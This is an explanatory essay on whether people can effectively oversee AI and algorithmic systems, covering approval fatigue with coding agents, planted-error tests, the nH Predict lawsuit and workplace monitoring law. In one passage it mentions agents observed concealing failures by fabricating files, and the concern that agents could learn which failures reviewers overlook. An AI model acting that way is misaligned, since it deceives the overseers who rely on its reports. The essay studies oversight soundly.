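The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the league changed its definition of the strike zone at the same time. Lee and colleagues measured all 12 seasons against the 2026 zone, so some of the earlier "mistakes" may have been correct under the rules of the day. They adjusted their estimates of the boundary for differences between the definitions, but all umpires got the new zone and the challenge system together. Umpires could have moved their boundary because they feared being overruled, because they were learning a new definition,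 or for both reasons.

The tennis explanation doesn't easily apply to baseball either, because correcting a ball or strike call doesn't require a ruling on whether to replay the pitch. Catchers and pitchers, who gain when a ball becomes a strike, challenged more readily than batters. If umpires had only feared the side that challenged more, they should have called more strikes rather than fewer. However, Almog and colleagues cite research by Constantine Michopoulos and others showing that uneven pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds within a game.

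### How long a correction lasts

Lee and colleagues also compared umpires' calls after a successful challenge with their calls after an unsuccessful one. When the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's boundary moved outward for the rest of the game (p = 0.014). The opposite correction seemed to move it inward, but that result could be due to chance (p = 0.145). The changes were mainly at the edge where the mistake had occurred.

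By the start of the umpire's next game, neither change was detectable, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect. If refund reviewers respond the same way, an employer should not assume that one corrected case will improve their decisions next week.

Umpires' long-standing biases in favour of star players also narrowed in 2026, most clearly for batters. Umpires had generally called a smaller strike zone for batters with several All-Star selections, which helped those batters, and had tended to call a larger one for star pitchers. Similarly, a reviewer in a refund shop might become less lenient towards regular customers when she knows that an AI will check her work.

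Umpires still called the largest strike zone when the batter was one ball away from a walk and had no strikes, and the smallest when he was one strike away from being out and had no balls. The narrower gap between stars and other players may have come from the new definition of the zone rather than the challenges, so it is only weak evidence that review reduces favouritism.

### Which mistakes come to light

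Players overturned 54% of the calls they challenged in the first season (Blum, 2026, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*). Players mostly challenge calls that look wrong, so the umpires' error rate across all pitches was far below 54%. In the sample Lee and colleagues used to study challenges, players challenged about 5% of the calls they could have.

Players also let many clear mistakes stand. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, batters challenged between 19% and 30% of the time, and the fielding side between 31% and 65%. Players can't measure a pitch by eye, and a failed challenge leaves them with one fewer to use later. In tennis, review corrected only 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls within 100 mm of the line.

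A system that relies on challenges therefore gives officials a biased record of their mistakes. The bias would probably be worse in a refund shop, because customers may complain when the reviewer wrongly refuses them, but few will report an overpayment. If complaints were the shop's only source of corrections, its reviewers would mainly learn to be generous.

### Staff scored on agreement with an algorithm

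Hawk-Eye checked officials' calls against where the ball had landed. Some employers, by contrast, have reportedly judged staff by how closely they followed an algorithm's prediction, which may be wrong. The best-known case concerns naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. Its nH Predict algorithm estimates how many days of care a patient will need in a rehabilitation facility or nursing home after leaving hospital.

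Managers gave clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' rehab stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to internal documents reported by the health news site STAT and described in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that the goal was for 2023 and staff who missed it risked discipline (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

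A 1% margin leaves very little room for judgement. If the algorithm projects 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The margin would be more useful if it applied to an employee's average. An employee with 100 patients, each projected to need 20 days, could then allow 20 extra days in total, enough for four patients to stay five days longer. To give a fifth patient the same extension, the employee would have to send another patient home early or miss the target.

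Such a target directly rewards overreliance. The algorithm compares each patient with a database of about six million others, and its projection could be right on average but badly wrong for someone who develops an infection on day 15. An employee who notices the error and extends the stay scores worse against the target than one who misses it. In the model from the Upwork experiment, rewarding people for following the AI in this way lowers accuracy.

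No published data show how many wrong projections naviHealth's staff corrected, or whether they corrected fewer because of the target. The reported documents are evidence that managers set the target. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit allege that the company used the algorithm to override doctors and that patients lost necessary care as a result.

A UnitedHealth spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit has no merit and that the company doesn't use nH Predict to decide coverage. The spokesperson said the company bases those decisions on the government's Medicare criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

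### Where the lawsuit stands

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had fractured his leg and ankle. According to Potter's account of the complaint, the insurer covered about 19 days of his rehab, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

A judge later allowed part of the case to proceed, and the court refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the evidence it must share (Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents, granting at least part of the families' requests in six of seven categories (Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). These disclosure orders do not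 decide whether the allegations are true.

Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Minnesota Says UnitedHealth Must Produce AI Details* (2026) described the lawsuit in March as a putative class action, meaning that the families sought to represent other patients but the court had not yet approved it. Potter described the case as continuing on 29 September 2026. If it reaches trial, the documents could show how managers used the target, which would be better evidence about oversight than anything now public.

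The complaint about nH Predict alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. News stories and social media posts often call the 90% figure nH Predict's error rate, but, like baseball's 54%, it is not an error rate for all decisions. By the complaint's figures, about two of every 1,000 patients would appeal, and nearly all who appealed would win. The other 998 include people with good cases who were too ill or tired to appeal, and people who had no case.

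Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of private Medicare insurers' denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of the time. Because appeals often succeed across the industry, the 90% figure is weaker evidence against nH Predict in particular, though this doesn't clear the algorithm. High success rates might instead suggest that the whole industry denies too many claims.

Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit. Cigna faces one over a different system, PxDx. The plaintiffs allege that PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, the doctors couldn't have read the patients' files, so they lacked the knowledge of each case that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, regardless of their pay or targets.

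### Approving an agent's requests

People who supervise AI agents leave a different kind of record. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asks its user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Anthropic can therefore count how often users approve or refuse an action, interrupt the agent, or let it proceed without asking.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) gives a rate of 97% for individual commands, which it attributes to data that Anthropic collected. The two figures may cover different requests or periods, so they aren't evidence that approval rates have risen.

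A high approval rate could be a sign of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them, or it could mean that the agent rarely asks for anything unreasonable. The approval rate doesn't show which. As an illustration, three hypothetical users each receive 1,000 requests and approve 970.

| | Bad requests, of 1,000 | Bad requests refused | Sound requests refused | Bad requests approved |
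|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user, fairly good agent | 30 | 28 | 2 | 2 |
| User who refuses 3% at random, poor agent | 100 | 3 | 27 | 97 |
| User who refuses 3% at random, excellent agent | 2 | 0 | 30 | 2 |

The careful user catches nearly every bad request, while the two random users do no better than if they weren't reading the requests. Yet the third user lets through no more bad requests than the first, because the agent makes so few. An employer that looked only at approval rates, or even at how often something went wrong, could mistake the third user for a good reviewer until the agent got worse.

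Refusals are also an imperfect measure of mistakes. A user may refuse a harmless command because she has changed her mind.

*Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* reports that users refused plans for a whole task more often than single commands, and takes this as a sign that they had come to approve confirmation prompts without checking them. That may be right, because a plan shows what the agent is trying to do, while a single command may be hard to judge out of context. But a plan also gives users more to object to. If users examined every step equally carefully and objected to 3% of steps, they would object to something in about 26% of ten-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁰). A higher refusal rate for plans therefore does not prove that users were ignoring single commands.

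### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code are more likely to stop approving each action. According to Resilient Cyber's summary of the results, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

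Experienced users also interrupt the agent more. Their interruption rate is about 9%, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. They still seem to supervise the agent, but many have apparently switched from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

This could be a better use of users' attention if it spares them hundreds of trivial requests. But it works only for mistakes they can notice in time and undo. Users can still fix a bad function after an agent has written it, but interrupting the agent after it has emailed every customer doesn't help. Users may also interrupt for reasons other than mistakes, such as remembering something they forgot to mention. Neither rate shows how many of the agent's errors users caught.

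Anthropic describes the change as a steady accumulation of trust, but it measured reliance. A user might turn on automatic approval because she trusts the agent, is tired of the requests, or has moved her work to a protected copy of the system where mistakes do little harm. Anthropic notes that part of the shift may come from people changing the default settings because they prefer greater independence.

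The comparison may also overstate how much individuals change. The data on automatic approval come from people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day or more. People who disliked or distrusted the agent would probably have stopped using it long before that point, and those who remained may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

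Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before stopping, according to jc-aiwiki, and this barely changed over the period studied. The longest stretches, about one in 1,000, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. By January, watching one of these from start to finish would take longer than the half-hour after which Bainbridge thought even a motivated person loses concentration. A supervisor who checked only the finished work would know less about how the agent had produced it.

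## Proposals, tests and laws for monitoring reviewers

People who approve an AI agent's requests all day may gradually become worse at judging them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities needed to supervise them. They want developers and employers to design the job around the reviewer's attention and skill, and their proposals include measuring how well reviewers check requests.

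### How supervising agents could erode oversight

They argue that somebody has to watch an agent while it works, because agents can take actions that nobody can undo, a check of the final output can miss errors, and developers can't test every possible sequence of steps in advance. But the person watching, they say, receives a fast stream of plans, tool calls and approval requests, usually while doing something else. Many people approve without looking closely. They also lose skill at the underlying work, as Bainbridge warned, which makes the agent's mistakes harder to recognise.

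Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions to them. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent, training on those approvals could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careless approval even easier.

The evidence for complacency and approval fatigue is fairly good, though much of it comes from studies of older automation. Some evidence concerns agents directly. In research cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

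The evidence that people lose skill is weaker. An observational study of doctors who performed colonoscopies after exposure to AI can't rule out the effects of other changes at their clinics. Another study found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a chatbot, but that may only mean they were doing less of the work at the time, not that they had lost the ability. Both studies are about people using AI, so applying them to people who check its work is an inference. A refund reviewer who reads every order history, for example, may keep her skills.

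The feedback loop is conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call it "potential". They cite evidence that people prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them, but no case in which training on tired reviewers' approvals made an agent harder to oversee. They also worry that agents could learn which failures reviewers overlook. Researchers have observed agents concealing failures, for example by fabricating files, but that doesn't show the agents had learned an individual reviewer's habits.

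Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up, and that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise. Agents do differ from search engines in this way, but that doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Participants in the coding experiment fixed nearly twice as many silent defects in their second round as in their first.

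They partly accept another objection, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. But explanations can be wrong, and reading them takes the same attention that long sessions use up, so tired people would still need breaks. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed supports this reply, since it left people more confident when they missed an error.

Others object that people won't need to oversee agents once developers have aligned them, meaning the agents reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail some of them. Better alignment could still greatly reduce errors, but people tend to be worse at finding errors when errors are rarer.

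### Five ways to measure a reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to detect declining oversight. For each warning sign, the table adds a harmless explanation and a way a refund reviewer could game the measure. These additions are inferences rather than findings.

| Measure | Warning sign | Harmless explanation | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | It falls while the approval rate stays the same, or doesn't rise for harder cases | She has learned the work | Wait before clicking |
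| Override pattern | She disagrees less over time, or as cases become more complex | The agent has improved | Override a few cases at random |
| Requests for evidence | She doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise | The file already shows enough | Open the order history without reading it |
| Planted errors | She misses known mistakes | The planted mistakes are unusually hard | Learn what planted mistakes look like |
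| Audits | A second reviewer disagrees with her past decisions | The cases were close calls | Take more care over the kinds of case that auditors choose |

Review time, override patterns and requests for evidence show only that a reviewer's behaviour has changed. Planted errors and audits come closer to measuring oversight quality because they compare the reviewer's decisions with independently established answers.

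Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers can reuse the data to appraise staff. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. They do not settle how to balance these risks against the benefits. They suggest that a missed planted error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining, but they also want employers to reward high-quality oversight, which would probably require scoring individuals.

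Bussewitz reports that three American universities investigated some of the most common workplace monitoring programs. They found that the programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with hundreds of data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it.

### Why people miss rare errors

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. It differs from the vigilance decrement, which depends on how long someone has been watching. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer has raised miss rates in experiments from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible.

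Most of the effect comes from people requiring stronger evidence before they report a target, so they also raise fewer false alarms. That is partly a sensible response to rare targets. But people may also stop searching sooner and so never look at the evidence that would have changed their minds.

Feedback can make the problem worse. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people who were told after each decision whether they were right became more reluctant to report rare targets. Nearly all of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. If the shop told its reviewer "correct" after every sound approval, she might learn to stop looking for problems.

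Researchers have tried many remedies for the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets that rarely appear, without much success. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't yet looked at. In one experiment, filming people as they searched improved their detection overall but did not reduce the effect. Recording reviewers might therefore make them more careful in general but still prone to missing rare errors.

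A more successful method is to insert a burst of cases in which targets are common and tell people how they did. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport agents examined five sets of X-rayed bags, with many banned items in the fourth set and few in the others. The agents found a larger share of the items in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the benefit usually wears off within a few dozen cases. In one earlier experiment, bursts also raised false alarms so much that sensitivity stayed about the same.

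### Whether planted errors help people find real ones

Planting errors throughout the work would keep errors from seeming rare. Becker and colleagues tested this with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary condition, 10% of 250 displays contained a T, and students received no feedback. For about half of the students, another condition scattered 50 more displays among these, each containing a T and followed by feedback. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, for which they still received no feedback.

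So planted targets can help people find real ones, but in this experiment the planted and real targets were identical. In a second experiment, with 160 students, the target could be a T or an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students became much better at finding real targets of that kind and no better at finding the other. When 20% of the planted targets were of a given kind, students became slightly better at finding real targets of that kind.

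Eye tracking of 32 more students suggests that this happens because planted targets change where people look first. Adding planted targets raised the share of real targets the students found from 68.0% to 75.6%. They looked first at letters resembling the target that the researchers planted most often, but didn't inspect more items before deciding that nothing was there.

False alarms stayed very rare in these experiments, at about 2% or less in the first two. Becker and colleagues take this as evidence of better discrimination rather than greater suspicion. That is plausible, but an experiment could easily miss a modest increase when false alarms are so rare.

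Chen and Howe got less encouraging results when they simulated breast screening. In Australia, two radiologists normally read each scan, and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe compared this double reading with a single reader who received planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. They told the readers about the planted targets in advance, because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists.

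In Chen and Howe's more realistic experiment, planting targets increased both correct detections and false alarms, and sensitivity was about the same as with double reading. They concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial. Only 14 people served as first readers in each experiment, so the estimates are rough. The comparison also sets a high standard, because planted targets had to beat having a second person read every image. It doesn't show whether a single reader does better with planted targets than without them.

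### False threats at airports

Many airports routinely use threat image projection, which inserts an X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the item, the system immediately reveals that it was fake, and the screener must then examine the bag again without it.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from a European airport. The records covered about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners, who knew the system was monitoring them. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners detected the item in 79% of the 1,184 tests analysed.

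Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in covert tests. A planted-image score one standard deviation higher went with about 46% higher odds of finding the real item, the equivalent of finding about 85% of such items rather than 79%. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure an ability that matters, though the match is far from perfect. Screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone will detect 90% of real threats.

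The study had no comparison group of screeners who weren't shown planted images, so the result doesn't show that the images made anyone better at finding real items. Scores on planted images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues can't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from having seen the images before. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, found telltale flaws in about one in six planted images, though these had a small effect on detection.

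Planted images can also falsely reassure screeners. If screeners encounter threats only in planted images, they may assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it planted nothing. Buser and colleagues therefore think airports still need covert tests. Those tests can also cover manual searches, which planted images can't.

Scoring individual screeners reliably takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues calculated the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from real differences rather than luck. On average, a reliability of 0.7 took 125 planted images per screener, and 0.8 took 214. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. By the final six months, screeners had become so similar that reaching 0.8 required 324 images, and 82% of screeners had not seen that many.

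### Planting errors in the refund queue

In the refund shop, software could occasionally replace the agent's sound proposal with a faulty one. It would have to cancel the reviewer's decision on the faulty proposal before any money moved, then give the reviewer the real one. The shop should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not which cases contain them. Airport screeners know about the practice, and it still raised detection among the readers Chen and Howe studied after they had been told about it.

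The shop would also have to plant several kinds of error. Duplicate payments are easy to create, but the letter experiments suggest that planting only duplicates would train the reviewer to look for duplicates. She might then be no better at catching a refund that applies last month's returns policy. Past complaints and audits could supply examples of other kinds, but the shop can't plant a kind of error that nobody has noticed yet.

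Signal detection theory shows how planting errors could also do harm. In the earlier example, the reviewer has d' = 1.5, 20 of 1,000 decisions are faulty, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Adding 30 planted errors raises the share of faulty cases from 2% to about 5%. If she takes planted errors as seriously as real ones, her best criterion falls by about 0.6.

| Reviewer | Real faults caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Cost of mistakes to the shop |
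|---|---|---|---|
| Well-judged criterion (c = 0), nothing planted | 15 | 222 | $890 |
| The same reviewer with 30 planted errors | 18 | 436 | $1,040 |
| Reluctant to override (c = 1), nothing planted | 8 | 39 | $1,250 |
| The same reviewer with 30 planted errors | 13 | 125 | $950 |

Planting errors helps a reviewer who was too reluctant to override, but it makes a well-calibrated reviewer too suspicious. The shop would therefore need to count false alarms as well as catches. The airport's system recorded only whether screeners found the planted images, so Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate sensitivity or criterion. Auditing a random sample of the sound decisions that the reviewer overrode would fill this gap.

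The shop should also wait before ranking people. If the reviewer decides 400 cases a day and 3% contain planted errors, she sees 12 such cases a day. Reaching 214 would take about 18 working days, assuming the airport's figures apply to refunds.

### Reducing the number of approvals

Mitchell and colleagues propose some remedies for approval fatigue that involve no monitoring. Developers can set limits within which an agent may act without asking, and can group related actions so that the user reviews a finished piece of work. Software can check anything that doesn't require judgement. Employers can provide breaks, rotate tasks, and have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. A reviewer can record her own decision before she sees the agent's, so that its answer doesn't influence hers, though this takes more time.

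The benefit depends on which cases are removed. Suppose the shop lets the agent pay refunds under $20 by itself, which removes 600 of every 1,000 cases from the queue, including 2 of the 20 faulty ones. The reviewer then has two and a half times as long for each remaining case, and 4.5% of those cases are faulty, nearly as high a share as planting 30 errors produced. However, nobody reviews the two faulty small refunds.

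Automatic checks can have the opposite effect. If software catches 15 of the 20 faults before they reach the reviewer, she has to find the other 5 among 985 cases, and they will probably be the subtle ones. The checks are still worth having, but her catch rate may fall.

Breaks have some experimental support, since they kept detection almost constant in Bergum and Lehr's lamp-watching task. The other remedies have less direct support. Mitchell and colleagues list them as ideas from earlier research and did not test them together on people who supervise agents.

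### A dashboard for punishment or for support

Suppose the refund reviewer catches 80% of planted errors in the first two hours of her shift and 55% in the last two. A manager could put the 55% in her appraisal, or could use it to move her break, shorten her shift on refunds and give the hardest cases to reviewers who have just started their shifts. No trial has compared these two uses of the data among people who check AI, so the comparison here is inferred from other evidence.

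Using the score to punish the reviewer gives her a reason to protect it. She may learn to recognise planted errors, warn colleagues about them, or flag anything that looks odd. She also has less reason to admit that she is tired, which the shop needs to know. If she considers the score unfair, she may put in less of the voluntary care that dashboards don't record.

Using the data for support should preserve more of that care and keep the measurements more accurate. It can also be less invasive, because the shop can find out when attention drops by pooling all its reviewers' results by hour of the shift, without ever looking at individual scores. Ten reviewers would together see 120 planted errors a day, so the pattern would show up much sooner than with one reviewer.

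But removing all consequences might not work best either. In the aviation experiments, people accountable for accuracy made fewer errors than people who weren't. Some reviewers may also keep missing errors after rest and training, and a responsible employer would have to move them to other work. Staff may see even retraining as a punishment. Airport screeners who score below a set threshold often have to complete remedial training and recertify before they can screen again. An employer that plans something similar should tell reviewers at the start, because those who find out later will have good reason to distrust its next promise.

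### European rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems classed as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to overreliance, interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse it. Under Article 26, organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks like this contain little about whether an overseer can realistically do all of it at every decision.

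Article 26 also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The high-risk list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, or allocates tasks according to individual behaviour.

The refund shop's agent probably isn't high-risk if it decides ordinary refunds, so the Act wouldn't require anyone to review its decisions. But if the shop used AI to rate the reviewer, that AI would be high-risk, and the shop would have to tell her about it and appoint someone competent to oversee it. A dashboard that only adds up her review times and overrides might not count as AI.

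Under the 2024 text of the Act, these duties would begin to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems used in employment. The date now in force is in the consolidated text. The Act's ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since 2 February 2025.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data on the dashboard whether or not AI is involved. Employers must tell workers what data they collect and why, and they may not reuse it for an incompatible purpose. If the shop told its reviewers that it was planting errors only to schedule breaks, it would find it hard to justify using the scores to choose whom to dismiss.

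The Platform Work Directive goes further for companies that organize work through digital platforms, such as delivery apps and some online task sites. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must explain their automated monitoring and decision systems to workers, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The people who oversee these systems must have the authority to override them, and the directive protects those people from dismissal or discipline for doing that job. A refund reviewer who feared that overrides would count against her would need something close to this protection, but it wouldn't apply to her because it covers people who oversee the systems that manage platform workers.

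### Rules in Britain and the United States

In Britain, data protection law also requires employers to be open about monitoring. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on fully automated decisions but kept some safeguards for significant ones. People must be able to learn about such a decision, contest it and have a human intervene. A decision counts as fully automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it, so an employer couldn't avoid these duties by having a manager approve an algorithm's dismissals without reading them.

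The United States has no general federal law on AI monitoring at work, so the rules depend heavily on the state. Since 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor email, internet use or phone calls to notify new staff in writing. California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making will apply to significant employment decisions from 1 January 2027. Under these regulations, human involvement means that a person can interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and change the decision. This definition resembles two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, knowledge and causal power, but it doesn't require evidence that the person catches mistakes.

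California has also recently passed four laws on automation at work, including SB 947, according to *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026). Lansing calls them "beginner guardrails". Around the same time, researchers and labour organizations published a report on dozens of monitoring products in the state, some of which keep collecting data outside working hours.

Rules on disclosure seem to be popular with workers. PCWPlus' *Nem fogjátok elhinni, de az emberek nagy része nem akarja* reports on a 2026 survey by Owl Labs, which sells video-conferencing equipment. In the survey, 82% of respondents wanted the law to require companies to tell staff about monitoring tools, and 59% thought their employer monitored them. The survey was part of research on more than 8,000 office workers in four countries. Almost anyone would agree to being told more, so the 82% is weak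 evidence of how much monitoring workers would accept once they knew about it. Pooled studies suggest that openness about monitoring improves attitudes more than it reduces stress.

### Green's criticism of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that, on the available evidence, people can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Green concluded that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms and shift responsibility from the agencies and companies that chose the system to the staff who operate it.

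Green proposed that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and then obtain democratic approval. Under this approach, assigning a person to check a bad system would not be enough to make it acceptable.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of the criticism. Citing Green, they acknowledge that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible, and they warn that poor design can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. But they treat this as a reason to design oversight better. In their framework, one person might correct individual outputs, while system designers look for trends across many cases and compliance officers can order a system to be retrained. This could catch patterns that appear only in aggregate, such as slightly smaller refunds for customers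 with foreign names.

Mitchell and colleagues offer a similar reply. They agree that people rarely ask whether effective oversight of a given system is possible. They argue that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits can still work when a reviewer's judgement is failing, because these measures don't depend on her noticing the failure.

These replies make better oversight plausible but don't show that it would be good enough. In both the airport's covert tests and the coding experiment, people caught many errors but missed some. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the missed errors cause. A shop may be able to tolerate them, but a hospital or benefits office may not.

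Green's demand for evidence is therefore reasonable even to someone more optimistic about reviewers. One test before launch wouldn't meet that demand for long, because agents change and reviewers can become complacent as an agent's record improves. To show that its oversight still works, an employer has to keep testing its reviewers, which means monitoring them.
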